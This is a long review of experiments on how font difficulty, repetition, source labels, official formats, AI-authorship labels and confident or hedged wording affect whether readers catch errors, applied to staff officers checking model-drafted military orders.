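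### Moses, Noah and a hard-to-read font

To study whether people notice errors, psychologists often ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. People usually answer "two" even though they know that Noah built the Ark, an effect called the Moses illusion.

The leading explanation is that people match a sentence loosely against what they know and look closer only if the match is poor. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures to whom God gave commands involving water, so the match is close enough for people to miss the error. They do catch it when the question names Nixon instead. People can miss the error even when they know the facts. In experiments by Reder and Kusbit (1991), people who had just studied the correct facts answered questions better and faster, but they were no better at spotting the distorted ones. The military equivalent would be a real battalion placed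 under the wrong brigade, or a phase line called COPPER where the division's order has COBALT.

Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, tested whether a hard-to-read font would make people read more carefully. They gave 32 undergraduates two questions, printed in either black Arial or a grey script font. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer if taken literally, and told students to write "can't say" for those. The first question was an ordinary one, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives, and the second was the Moses question. A second experiment, with 60 undergraduates, replaced the Moses question with one about what swallowed Joshua, a name substituted for Jonah.

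| Experiment and font | Fell for the trick | Spotted the trick | Answered "Switzerland" | Both questions, share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moses, easy font | 88% | 6% | 88% | 47% |
| Moses, hard font | 53% | 40% | 53% | 47% |
| Joshua, easy font | 47% | 23% | 63% | 43% |
| Joshua, hard font | 23% | 40% | 50% | 45% |

People often cite the fall from 88% to 53% as proof that difficulty sharpens attention. They less often mention that correct answers to the ordinary question fell by exactly the same amount. Some students who would have written "Switzerland" wrote "don't know" or named another country. Song and Schwarz had expected this. In their account, difficulty makes people distrust the first answer that comes to mind, which helps when that answer is wrong and hurts when it is right. (In the Joshua experiment, the drop on the ordinary question was small enough to be chance.)

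The last column of the table, calculated from the reported counts, shows no worthwhile gain in overall accuracy. Half the questions in these experiments were faulty, but most drafts would contain a smaller share of errors. If one question in ten had a false premise, the percentages from the Moses experiment would mean that, over 100 questions, the hard font prevented three or four wrong answers and more than 30 right ones. That might still be worthwhile if every lost right answer became a "don't know" that led someone to check a map, but about half of the students who failed to answer "Switzerland" in the hard font named the wrong country.

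Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) reports a 2012 test in which two researchers put the Moses question to 539 people waiting for the Fourth of July fireworks in Boston. In a normal font 69% answered "two", compared with 66% in a hard one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz* (Kwon, 2024), which tested 52 people online, did find a difference, with 92% answering "two" in the easy font and 69% in the hard one (p = 0.04). In Kwon's study the hard font did not reduce correct answers to the Switzerland question, which 58% answered correctly in the hard font and 50% in the easy one.

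The Boston study is ten times the size of Kwon's. A rough calculation from its percentages puts the benefit of the hard font between minus 5 and plus 11 percentage points, which rules out anything like the 35 points in the original. But Kwon, like Song and Schwarz, had warned participants to look out for faulty questions, and the Boston researchers had not. Perhaps a hard font helps only people who already expect a trick. This is a guess, because nobody has compared the two fonts with and without the warning in a single large experiment.

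Three experiments reported in *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, 2025) count against the standard view that people who miss the error sense nothing wrong and can correct themselves only through deliberate effort. If they do sense a faint conflict, a reviewer might do better to note every slight hesitation than to try to read everything more slowly.

### Reasoning puzzles in a faint font

The claim that difficulty makes people think harder became famous largely through a 2007 experiment by Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues. They gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Students who read the test in ordinary type solved 1.90 problems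 on average, while those who read it in small, pale grey italics solved 2.45. The result appeared in bestselling books, including Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

Meyer and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, 13 of them their own. The 7,367 participants solved an average of 1.43 problems in the normal font and 1.42 in the hard one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved in the hard font to 0.05 more. The original study was the only one of the 17 to find a significant benefit from the hard font.

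They also found that the original result came entirely from a problem about machines making widgets, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard-to-read font and only 4 of 20 in the normal one. The font had made no difference to the bat-and-ball problem. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved the widget problem, so the group with the normal font had apparently done unusually badly by chance. If that group had matched other Princeton students, the difference between fonts would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.36).

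Defenders of the original finding proposed that a hard font helps only able people, because extra thought doesn't help someone who can't solve the problem. In tests by Meyer and colleagues, Yale students did no better with the hard font (2.09 against 2.16), and neither did people with high scores on an intelligence test. The most direct test was of 2,145 people who could solve all three problems once told that the tempting answers were wrong. Before that hint, they had averaged 2.46 in the normal font and 2.45 in the hard one.

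People took about 53 seconds with the hard-to-read font, up from about 50. They may have spent the extra three seconds deciphering letters or wondering about the choice of font. An observer could easily mistake a reader's extra time on a page for closer scrutiny.

Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, tested two remaining possibilities: that participants lacked the arithmetic to benefit from thinking harder, and that the effect might appear in problems without numbers. Their experiment with 310 people found no benefit in either case. Across 18 experiments, including this one, the effect was g = −0.01 (interval −0.05 to 0.03). They calculated that the data were about 150 times more probable if the font had no effect than if it helped.

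In a further experiment with 311 people, Sirota and colleagues told participants to pay attention to the verbal problems and reflect on them. Solution rates rose substantially. So these participants had been capable of more careful thought, and a direct request prompted it, which an awkward font had failed to do.

The record for other tasks is mixed. Meyer and colleagues list one successful and four failed attempts to show that a hard-to-read font improves judgments of logical arguments. They found that it slightly reduced betting on the favourite in American football, from 61.5% to 60%, but the effect disappeared when they phrased the question differently. Several groups have found that people remember text better when the font is hard to read, though others have not. Better memory would help an officer who has to brief an order without notes, but it would not correct errors in the order.

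### Typos as a warning sign

Unlike hard-to-read type, which has no bearing on content, a typo is a real mistake, and a reader might reasonably take it as a sign of carelessness and look for others. Maheswaran and Chaiken's work suggested something similar, since people with an unimportant task became more careful when parts of a message conflicted. If visible slips have this effect, a language model that removes them all also removes a useful prompt to check the text.

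Hsu and Kaiser (2025), in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, tested whether noticing a slip in the text makes people read more deeply. They added a typo to Moses-type questions, which contain an error of meaning, or left out a word. Across three studies, the slip tended to distract people from the error of meaning. They found no clear evidence that noticing the slip led to deeper reading, and they suggest that shallow reading may be the default.

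A person who finds a misspelling may feel that they have already found the mistake. In a rough draft, a reviewer could therefore focus on commas and miss the wrong crossing time. Clean text could even help a reviewer who knows to look for errors of substance. But a single slip in a single question gives a reader little reason for distrust. Ten misspelled unit names in an annex would give a reader much more reason to distrust its author, and the studies by Hsu and Kaiser don't cover that case.

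### Warnings and instructions to judge accuracy

Telling people that some of what they read may be false, the easiest remedy for the illusory truth effect, has shown little benefit. Ye and colleagues found a smaller effect in studies with such a warning before the first reading (g = 0.34) than in studies without one (0.44), but the difference disappeared once they accounted for other features of the experiments. Warnings just before the truth ratings made no difference either (0.38 against 0.37).

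Jalbert and colleagues found in 2020 that a warning before the first reading reduced the effect considerably. Their participants were told that a fairly large proportion of the statements were false, whereas Ye and colleagues counted even a remark that some statements might be false as a warning. Many published reports also omit whether participants were warned, so comparisons across studies are imprecise. A general caution seems to do little, but a specific and alarming one may do more. If given to a staff, it would have to be true, for instance that one in five of the last month's model-drafted timings was wrong.

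Asking people to judge truth as they read has worked much better. In the studies that Ye and colleagues collected, the illusory truth effect was 0.47 when people first read the statements passively and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each statement was. The effect was only 0.10, and not clearly different from zero, when they rated each statement's truth on first reading.

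Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, show the same contrast with product claims for invented brands. In their first experiment, 527 people read 60 claims and later rated the truth of those claims and 60 new ones. They rated the repeated claims as truer, even in a group for whom most of the claims carried the label "Advertising", so a generally untrustworthy setting did not prevent the effect. In the second experiment, participants judged the truth of each claim on first reading it, and later rated new and repeated claims as equally true.

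A staff officer who first reads a draft while fixing its paragraph numbers is doing something like the unrelated task in the experiments. By the time someone asks whether the figures are right, they seem familiar because the officer has already read them. If the experimental results apply to staff work, the officer should consider whether the figures are plausible before fixing the numbering.

Ye and colleagues note that the benefit of judging truth early seems to fade after about two days. It may come partly from people remembering their first verdict and repeating it, in which case someone who wrongly accepted 0400 on Monday will accept it again on Tuesday. People can also lose the extra belief that comes from repetition without being able to tell true statements from false ones. Bell and colleagues' participants had no way to find out which claims were correct.

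Judging carefully also helps, if people have attention to spare. In *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement* (Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello, 2016), 113 undergraduates rated repeated and new statements on a seven-point scale. Some were told to give their first impression and others to judge carefully, and half of each group also had to remember a string of eight characters. Repeated statements scored 1.45 points higher on average, but the gap was 1.03 among students who judged carefully with nothing else to remember. Judging carefully while remembering the string did not reduce the gap in this way. A second experiment varied the contrast of the text instead of repetition. Careful judges with free attention rated the faint statements truer, reversing the usual effect. Both results fit Chaiken's model, in which careful thinking requires capacity as well as motivation.

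Telling people exactly which statements were false had the strongest effect. According to Ye and colleagues' *Supplementary Information*, people who learned this after the first reading later rated the repeated false statements well below new ones (g = −0.90). Attaching a label such as "false" to a statement as people read it was less effective, leaving an estimate of 0.27. The first figure rests on only seven results and the second on five. Such corrections also require someone to have already found the errors.

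### From trivia to orders and assessments

The statements each person saw twice were chosen at random, so these experiments can show that repetition makes people more confident in a statement. They did not test whether more confident people open the source less often, because participants had no source to open.

The test material also favours surface cues. Researchers choose trivia that hardly anyone knows, so that participants have little to go on except a feeling. A logistics officer reading a fuel estimate can compare it with years of other estimates, but may know nothing about a village on the route. When reading about the village, the officer is in much the same position as a student judging whether Osorno is in Chile. In a real document, ease of reading would probably have the strongest effects in the parts furthest from the reader's specialty.

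Trivia statements are also independent of one another, unlike the parts of an order. A reader who sees a departure time, a distance and a speed can notice that the arrival time doesn't fit without consulting an outside source. The Moses question is closer to this, because the error is in the sentence and the reader already knows enough to catch it. But Song and Schwarz's participants answered two questions, one of them faulty, after a warning, and Kwon's spent less than two and a half minutes on the whole experiment. A reviewer may read for an hour and find one error, and people who expect few errors have good reason to stop looking for them. The experiments don't show how ease of reading would combine with that kind of boredom.

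The largest gap is that these experiments made text easier to read in different ways than language models do. The experimenters varied ink, type and repetition because they could change these without changing the words. Language models make text easy to read through grammar, familiar phrasing and orderly paragraphs. The nearest laboratory equivalent is a study of sayings by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), which Song and Schwarz cite. People were more inclined to accept "woes unite foes" than "woes unite enemies", which means the same thing but doesn't rhyme. The study changed the wording and kept the meaning, but the saying is only three words long. Rewriting a clumsy paragraph usually changes what it says as well as how it sounds, since a good editor also adds the missing "because" and changes "0400 ish" to "0400". A reader who then believes the paragraph may be responding to the firmer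 claim instead of the smoother prose.

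## Experiments on source labels and official-looking documents

Most of the experiments on ease of reading did not attribute their statements to any source, whereas military documents always come from someone. A reader who can't judge a claim can still judge its source. Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy the reader thinks that source is. An official format may affect readers only because they can tell from it which institution produced the text, or it may have an effect of its own.

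### The same article from Oppenheimer and from *Pravda*

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested the effect of a source's name on a history class at Yale. The students filled in what looked like a general opinion survey. Five days later they read four short articles on current disputes, each with an author or periodical named at the end. The experimenters attributed the same text to a trusted source for some students and a distrusted one for others. They attributed an article on whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had.

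The main results come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Net opinion change is the share of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position, minus the share in which a student moved away.

| Measure | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Net opinion change, straight after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Net opinion change, four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |
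| Quiz answers right, straight after reading | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Quiz answers right, four weeks later | 64.5% | 66.7% |

The source's name changed what students accepted but not how much they learned, so there is no sign that they read the trusted sources less attentively. Students were also more likely to find the reasoning sound when they trusted the source. Among those who already agreed with an article, 72% thought that its facts justified its conclusion when the source was trusted and 51% when it was distrusted. Among those who did not already agree, the figures were 50% and 37%.

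The averages combine topics with very different results. Oppenheimer produced a net change of 36% and *Pravda* none, but on the future of cinemas, a distrusted gossip columnist changed slightly more opinions than *Fortune* magazine did (17% against 13%).

A meta-analysis of 53 studies, with 4,502 participants, found that messages were more persuasive when attributed to a credible source than to a doubtful one, by an average of 0.42 standard deviations immediately after reading. This means that the average reader in the credible-source group was more persuaded than about 66% of the other group. The effect was largest (0.75) among people who had no opinion on the topic and knew little about it, and smallest (0.24) among people who had an opinion and knew a lot. A source label, like ease of reading, should therefore matter most in the parts of a document furthest from the reader's specialty.

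### How the effect of a source fades

Four weeks after the Yale experiment, students no longer agreed more with the trusted sources than with the distrusted ones. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points, while agreement with the distrusted sources had risen by 7.4, a delayed rise that psychologists call the sleeper effect. Most students could still name the source when asked, so Hovland and Weiss suggested that they no longer thought of it unprompted when they considered the topic.

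The rise in agreement with discredited messages, called the sleeper effect, is a shaky finding. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, describe the effect as "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate", except in one pair of earlier studies. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 sets of data and found that agreement with discredited messages rose by only 0.08 standard deviations over time. People who had received no message shifted by the same amount. Agreement with credible sources fell more clearly, by 0.21. The gap between credible and discredited sources therefore narrows mainly because the credible ones lose their advantage. In the meta-analysis of 53 studies, the gap narrowed from 0.42 to 0.23, whereas at Yale it disappeared completely.

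The sleeper effect was stronger under some conditions, including when people learned of the source's faults after reading the message. If staff documents follow the same pattern, a warning such as "AI draft, not validated" will wear off sooner in the last line than at the top. Reminders may help too. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, agreement with a distrusted source fell slightly (by 0.21 standard deviations) when the experimenters reminded people of the source just before the later test, and rose slightly (by 0.11) when they didn't, though chance could explain either change. To serve as a reminder, the warning would at least have to stay with a paragraph when someone copies it into an annex.

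Kumkale and Albarracín also found that messages from credible sources were no more persuasive than messages with no source information. They presume that people took the unnamed sources to be credible. On this evidence, readers trust a text by default, and a source label matters most when it gives them a reason to distrust the text.

### Source, repetition and pictures together

Four experiments at universities in Oslo and Mannheim varied the source along with other cues. Students rated the truth of statements on a scale from 1 to 6. In Oslo, a statement came from an institution with relevant expertise, from a layperson with an unrelated occupation, or from nobody. In Mannheim, the statements looked like Facebook posts. In the first Mannheim experiment, each post carried the name and logo of a real news outlet, the name and logo of an invented one, or neither. The second left out the posts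 with no source. These were the average ratings:

| Experiment | Students | Credible source | No source | Lay or invented source | Repeated | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, first | 87 | 4.36 | 4.06 | 3.73 | – | – |
| Oslo, second | 91 | 4.55 | 4.17 | 3.88 | 4.28 | 4.11 |
| Mannheim, first | 64 | 3.90 | 3.49 | 3.43 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
| Mannheim, second | 80 | 3.61 | – | 3.33 | 3.91 | 3.37 |

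Here, unlike in the persuasion studies, students rated statements with a credible source higher than statements with no source. Each student saw both kinds side by side, which may have made a missing source look suspicious.

Partial eta squared measures the share of variation that a factor accounts for after excluding the effects of the other factors. In the second Oslo experiment, it was 0.35 for source and 0.13 for repetition. In the second Mannheim experiment, repetition had the larger effect, at 0.29 compared with 0.18 for source. Adding illustrations that carried no evidence, as the first three experiments did, never changed the average rating by more than 0.05 points.

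The effects of source and repetition added together, so a doubtful source did not cancel the benefit of repetition. In the second Mannheim experiment, students rated repeated headlines from invented outlets as truer than new headlines from real ones. They also rated a headline as less true than a new one if it contradicted something they had read earlier, such as by naming Italy after they had read that Turkey produces 70% of the world's hazelnuts (3.14 against 3.37). This happened whichever outlet the headline came from. Similarly, a staff that has read a draft putting the battalion at Phase Line COBALT at 0400 may find a later correction to 0430 less plausible because they read 0400 first, even if the correction carries the division's name.

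Repeating a statement can also make its source seem more credible. In *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility*, Mattavelli, Brambilla and Unkelbach (2025) showed 90 people 40 statements from 40 individuals, half of them repeated. Participants rated the repeated statements as truer and the people who made them as more credible. In a second experiment, with 65 people, the added credibility extended to new statements from the same sources. A third, with 180 people, found no such effect when participants had not first rated the statements for truth, but a fourth, with 435, found it whether they had or not. The effect therefore probably exists, and it could reinforce itself if readers trust a tool more because they have seen its claim before, and then trust its next claim more as a result.

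### A seal, a tweet and a newspaper page

To test whether an official look has its own effect, researchers must keep the stated source the same and change only the appearance. Harris and Lin-Greenberg (2024) did this in *Is a Picture Worth 280 Characters?*, using three survey experiments on the American public. They wanted to find out whether researchers need realistic graphics in their surveys, but the results are also relevant to official documents.

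In the experiment whose material was closest to an intelligence product, all respondents read that a document labelled as an official assessment by the US intelligence community was circulating online. It described Russian involvement in Syrian chemical weapons attacks, and the government had neither confirmed nor denied that it was authentic. Some respondents then saw a realistic page with an official seal and a serial number, while the others read the same content as plain text.

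The seal made people more likely to doubt that the document was genuine. It made no reliable difference to whether they believed that Russia had supplied the weapons, expected other countries to believe it, or thought such a leak could happen. When Harris and Lin-Greenberg repeated the experiment on new respondents, with North Korea in place of Russia, the seal again increased doubt about the document.

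The researchers suspect that the page looked wrong because they had left out classification markings, whose use federal rules restrict. A large leak of real intelligence documents had been in the news shortly before, so some respondents may have known what to expect. Others may have doubted that an internet survey would show them a real leaked document. Trust in the document fell, but belief in its contents stayed the same. An imperfect imitation can arouse suspicion, but a language model that has processed many examples of a format is unlikely to leave out a standard heading.

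The same 1,511 people also took part in an experiment on a presidential threat against Iran, shown either as a realistic tweet or as plain text. The tweet format made no difference to how credible people found the threat. It seemed to increase support for the president's handling of the crisis, but that effect did not appear in a replication with 1,206 people (p = 0.26).

The third experiment, with 1,793 people, used an article about a possible American strike on a terrorist nuclear laboratory. Some versions described nuclear weapons as more effective than conventional ones, and others described the two as equally effective. Respondents were much more willing to approve a nuclear strike when it was described as more effective, but it made no difference whether the article looked like a newspaper page or plain text.

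Harris and Lin-Greenberg also ran equivalence tests, which assess whether an effect is small enough to disregard, because failing to detect an effect does not prove that there is none. The results supported their conclusion that appearance makes little difference on average.

The only possible sign of reduced scrutiny was that people spent about 34 seconds less on the newspaper page than others spent on the plain text, perhaps because a familiar layout encourages skimming. But these readers did about as well on questions about the details, and neither the tweet nor the sealed document shortened reading time. The closest the experiments came to measuring checking was asking respondents how likely they would be to look for more information if they heard of the strike in real life, which measures only intention. The newspaper layout had no effect on the answers, whereas giving nuclear weapons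 an advantage in the scenario made people much more likely to say they would look.

Participants in these experiments were never asked to act on a document's authority, so the results can't show whether a seal or letterhead makes people more likely to follow an instruction. The experiments also tested only one seal, and the participants were members of the public who had no duty to find mistakes.

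### Charts that look scientific

In four experiments with 623 participants in total, Dragicevic and Jansen (2017) found that text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and was sometimes less so. Their paper, *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, describes an attempt to reproduce a 2014 finding by Tal and Wansink, who reported that simple charts increased belief in a drug's efficacy, presumably because people associate charts with science.

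The researchers were testing a rival explanation, that a chart helps people judge how well the drug works. The chart seemed to improve understanding, though probably only slightly, and it contributed more to understanding than to persuasion. If this is right, a chart that persuades readers may do so by making the information clearer, not by misleading them with its appearance.

Dragicevic and Jansen accept that the original effect may appear under specific conditions. FORRT's online atlas of replication attempts, in its entry *Blinded with science*, lists their paper as the only attempt to replicate the study and records it as a failure. The evidence against the claim therefore comes from one team, but their four failures to replicate the effect are enough to stop treating the claim as established.

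In 2008, McCabe and Castel found that readers thought the reasoning in neuroscience articles made more sense when the articles included a brain image. Michael and colleagues repeated the work on a large scale in 2013 and found little or no effect.

### AI authorship as a source label

"Written with AI" is another source label, although readers often have to guess whether it applies. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) tested how people rate posts when they aren't told whether AI was used. They had two language models each rewrite six LinkedIn posts from before 2020 under four different instructions, which produced 48 altered versions. Each of the 214 participants rated one original and three altered posts before AI was mentioned, then judged whether a human had written each post without AI.

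This study fills part of a gap left by the experiments on fonts and contrast, because it used a language model to polish the text. The rewritten posts looked considerably different, with 42% more words and 92% more paragraphs on average. Yet they scored only 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.13), so an average effect of even a fifth of a point is unlikely. Because professionals had written the originals, the study can't show what happens when a model turns rough notes into finished prose.

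Posts scored higher when the model was instructed to add an idea that was not in the original. Compared with posts that the model had only refined, they scored 0.23 points higher for trustworthiness and 0.24 points higher for transparency, meaning how clearly a post showed what its information was based on. Readers could not know that the human author had neither supplied nor verified the new idea. An invented phase line in an operations order would be a similar addition.

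Participants were poor at recognising AI involvement. They judged 49% of the posts correctly and 38% wrongly, and answered "don't know" for the rest. They recognised 67% of the human posts but only 43% of the altered ones, because they tended to assume that a human had written a post. Asking the model to avoid sounding like AI did not make its posts harder to detect. Participants identified 45% of those posts as altered, compared with 39% of the posts it had simply refined.

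Joos and colleagues also asked participants what they had based their ratings on:

| Basis for judging a post | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Content | 96% |
| Writing style | 79% |
| Whether it sounded like AI | 64% |
| Formatting | 61% |
| Familiarity with the topic | 53% |
| Links | 50% |
| Length | 26% |

These figures are self-reports, and people may be wrong about what influenced their judgments. In Scholl and colleagues' experiments on clear and faint print, almost nobody could say what rule they had been following. The 61% who cited formatting might have given the same ratings without it, and length might have influenced some people who did not mention it. Participants who said they judged posts by whether they sounded like AI did tend to rate the altered posts lower than the originals, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.18). They could also hardly tell which posts were altered,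 so judging posts this way would be a poor method of finding the unreliable ones.

Experiments with explicit labels have had mixed results, according to Joos and colleagues. In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans. Participants found hosts less trustworthy if their profiles were labelled as written with an AI writing assistant. This happened when participants believed the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing, but not when they believed AI had written them all. In a larger experiment in 2024, Li and Yang labelled both AI-generated misinformation and human-written text as AI-generated. The label had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found either.

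The result with the mixed profiles suggests that an AI label works by contrast with unlabelled text. If so, it would lose its effect in a headquarters where every draft carries one. Marking which paragraphs a model wrote and which figures a named officer has verified would preserve the contrast and show the reader where to start checking.

A label that covers the whole draft can only make a reader more suspicious. Suppose it makes Reader A, from the earlier example of 100 statements, as suspicious as Reader B. A then catches six more errors but has 30 more flags to check, which takes three hours at six minutes each. The label is worthwhile if each missed error wastes an hour, because catching six saves six hours, but not if each wastes less than half an hour. This assumes that A checks every flag, whereas the experiments on AI labels measured only ratings.

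### Whether format acts alone

The results fit the view that an official look works mainly by identifying a source the reader trusts. In the Mannheim experiments, both real and invented news outlets had logos. Posts from invented outlets seemed no truer than posts with no source (3.43 against 3.49), while real outlets added 0.41 points. The government seal did not increase belief when respondents had already read whose document it was supposed to be. But the Mannheim logos always appeared with names, so those experiments can't show whether a familiar logo alone would make a post seem truer.

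A direct test would use four versions of the same order, varying whether the format is official or plain and whether the headquarters is named. If format works only by identifying the source, an official format should raise belief when the name is missing and have little effect when it is present. If format has an effect of its own, an official format should raise belief in both cases. Harris and Lin-Greenberg tested format only when respondents knew the claimed source.

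An officer usually knows which headquarters sent an order, so the format adds little information about the source. It may still suggest that the staff did the planning, as the costly-signal theory holds. Members of the public have no reason to conclude that from a seal, so their indifference to seals doesn't settle how officers respond to a complete five-paragraph order. An experimenter could test this by giving officers the same order from a named headquarters, telling half of them that a model had filled in the headings, and recording who measures the route to COBALT.

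## Experiments on confident and hedged wording in model output

A headquarters can state a crossing time flatly or hedge it without changing the time or the format. The experiments on this difference in wording use text written by language models, unlike most of the work on fonts, repetition and seals. Two of them asked people to find errors, and another used software to record whether people opened the sources.

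### Confident wording and planted errors

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, recruited 800 American online workers. Each saw one item, consisting of a photograph, a short description of an everyday situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's verdict. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments without human review.

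GPT-4 wrote the reasoning, and the researchers confirmed that it was sound. Some participants saw this original reasoning, and the rest saw versions in which the researchers had planted one of three kinds of error. An omission removed a step the verdict depended on, a contradiction reversed an earlier statement, and a hallucination added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the photograph nor the description.

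Each version came in three tones: confident (with phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that"), neutral ("likely", "suggests") and hedged ("might", "perhaps"). The content stayed the same and the average length differed by only 1.5 tokens, so neither content nor length can explain a difference between tones.

Participants flagged 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the hallucinations, but only 39.4% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the clean versions. By the formulas given earlier, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.7 for omissions. Readers can spot a contradiction by comparing two statements, but they have no text to examine when a step is missing. In an order, a similar omission would be an arrival time given without the distance or speed used to calculate it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may also have thought the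 missing step too obvious to need stating.

The confident tone lowered the odds that a person flagged an error, multiplying them by about 0.61 (logistic regression coefficient −0.49). At that ratio, a 50% chance of detection would fall to 38%, a 69% chance to about 58%, and a 39% chance to about 28%.

These are the raw averages. A "right" verdict here is one that matches the majority view of the people who labelled the scenarios.

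| Tone | Flagged an error, right verdict | Flagged an error, wrong verdict | Agreement (1–7), right / wrong | Trust (1–7), right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 38.3% | 62.3% | 5.11 / 2.52 | 3.58 / 1.78 |
| Confident | 31.2% | 52.0% | 4.97 / 2.46 | 3.54 / 1.76 |
| Hedged | 36.4% | 61.5% | 5.16 / 2.42 | 3.60 / 1.67 |

Averaged over both verdicts, flagging fell from about 50% in the neutral tone to 42% in the confident one. If the tones were evenly split, about 267 people saw each, so the margin of error on that fall is roughly eight points either way. The true effect could be anywhere from close to nothing to twice as large, and the experiment needs repeating. Hedging made almost no difference compared with the neutral tone.

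### Fewer errors seen, or fewer flags?

The confident tone may have made errors harder to see, or it may have made people less willing to call anything an error. The verdict had an effect of the second kind:

| Reasoning | Flagged, right verdict | Flagged, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

When the verdict was wrong, people flagged more of the reasoning, including the sound parts. The response bias measure, c, fell from about 0.9 to 0.1, while sensitivity (d′) did not improve and may have dropped, from 1.6 to 1.1. People seem to have treated a conclusion they disliked as evidence of a mistake in the argument. This suggests that an officer who expects the battalion to reach Phase Line COBALT at 0400 would be slow to question reasoning that supports that time.

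The same calculation isn't possible for tone, because Park and colleagues do not report how often people flagged clean reasoning in each tone. Their appendix breaks detection down by tone only for the three kinds of error. The averages by tone can't replace the missing figures because they appear to mix clean and flawed reasoning. With a right verdict, the three tones average 35.3%, the same as the four rates in the table above, while the three flawed kinds alone average 45.7%.

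Two different explanations would fit the observed fall in average flagging from 50% to 42%. Suppose that in the neutral tone people flagged 61% of flawed versions and 17% of clean ones. If the confident tone only made them more reluctant to flag, those rates would fall to about 52% and 12%. If it only made errors harder to see, people would flag about 50% of flawed versions and still flag 17% of clean ones. With three flawed versions for every clean one, the average would fall from 50% to about 42% in either case.

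People caught fewer errors, whether because they were reluctant to object or because they couldn't see the errors. The appendix shows a drop for all three kinds of error, with the largest for omissions. Encouraging readers to object would help only those who are reluctant, while readers who can't see the error need to know what to look for.

A test with a language model as the reviewer shows how much that knowledge can matter. Park and colleagues gave the model the same reasoning under three instructions:

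| Instruction to the model | Clean versions flagged | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Same, with definitions of the three errors | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Check especially for missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Definitions raised the detection of omissions by 48 points with no extra false alarms, a gain in sensitivity. With the pointed instruction, the model caught a few more omissions but flagged half of the clean versions and missed more errors of other kinds. A staff that asks a model to review an order would therefore do better to list the usual errors than to ask whether anything is wrong, although the list helps only with errors they have anticipated.

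### Why agreement and trust stayed the same

The confident tone changed average agreement by at most 0.14 points and trust by at most 0.04. Whether the verdict was right had a much larger effect. With clean reasoning, agreement fell from 5.86 for a right verdict to 2.54 for a wrong one, and trust fell from 4.45 to 1.97. Across participants, agreement and trust were closely correlated (r = 0.82).

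Confident wording did not increase trust here, although the confidence heuristic predicts that people trust a surer speaker more. A likely explanation is that people could form their own moral opinion from the photograph and the description, agreed with the verdict if it matched that opinion, and trusted the system if they agreed with the verdict. Tone could change how carefully they read the reasoning, but it could not change the verdict.

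An officer reading a draft often has no independent opinion about when a battalion will arrive. Tone might then affect what the officer believes as well as which errors they find, though this experiment can't show that. People in the experiment found fewer errors while their stated trust stayed level, so a survey of how far staff trust a tool could miss the effect of tone entirely.

### Assertive answers and crowd raters

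In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that people miss more factual errors in assertive answers. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. Hidden instructions told the models to be authoritative and persuasive, to be cautious and uncertain, or to vary the complexity of their language. Online workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and mark any errors. The researchers then marked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rate.

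| Instruction to the model | Factual errors according to the crowd | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers flagged three times as many cautious answers as assertive ones, although the cautious version had only half as many faulty answers. Even if every flag was correct, they found at most 57% of the faulty answers in the cautious version and 9% in the assertive one. The workers seem to have been readier to flag cautious answers, but this is a guess without counts of correct and false flags for the same answers.

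The comparison is less clean than the one by Park and colleagues. The models wrote different answers under each instruction, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong. The sample contained at most about 60 answers of each kind, so the rates could be off by about ten points, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

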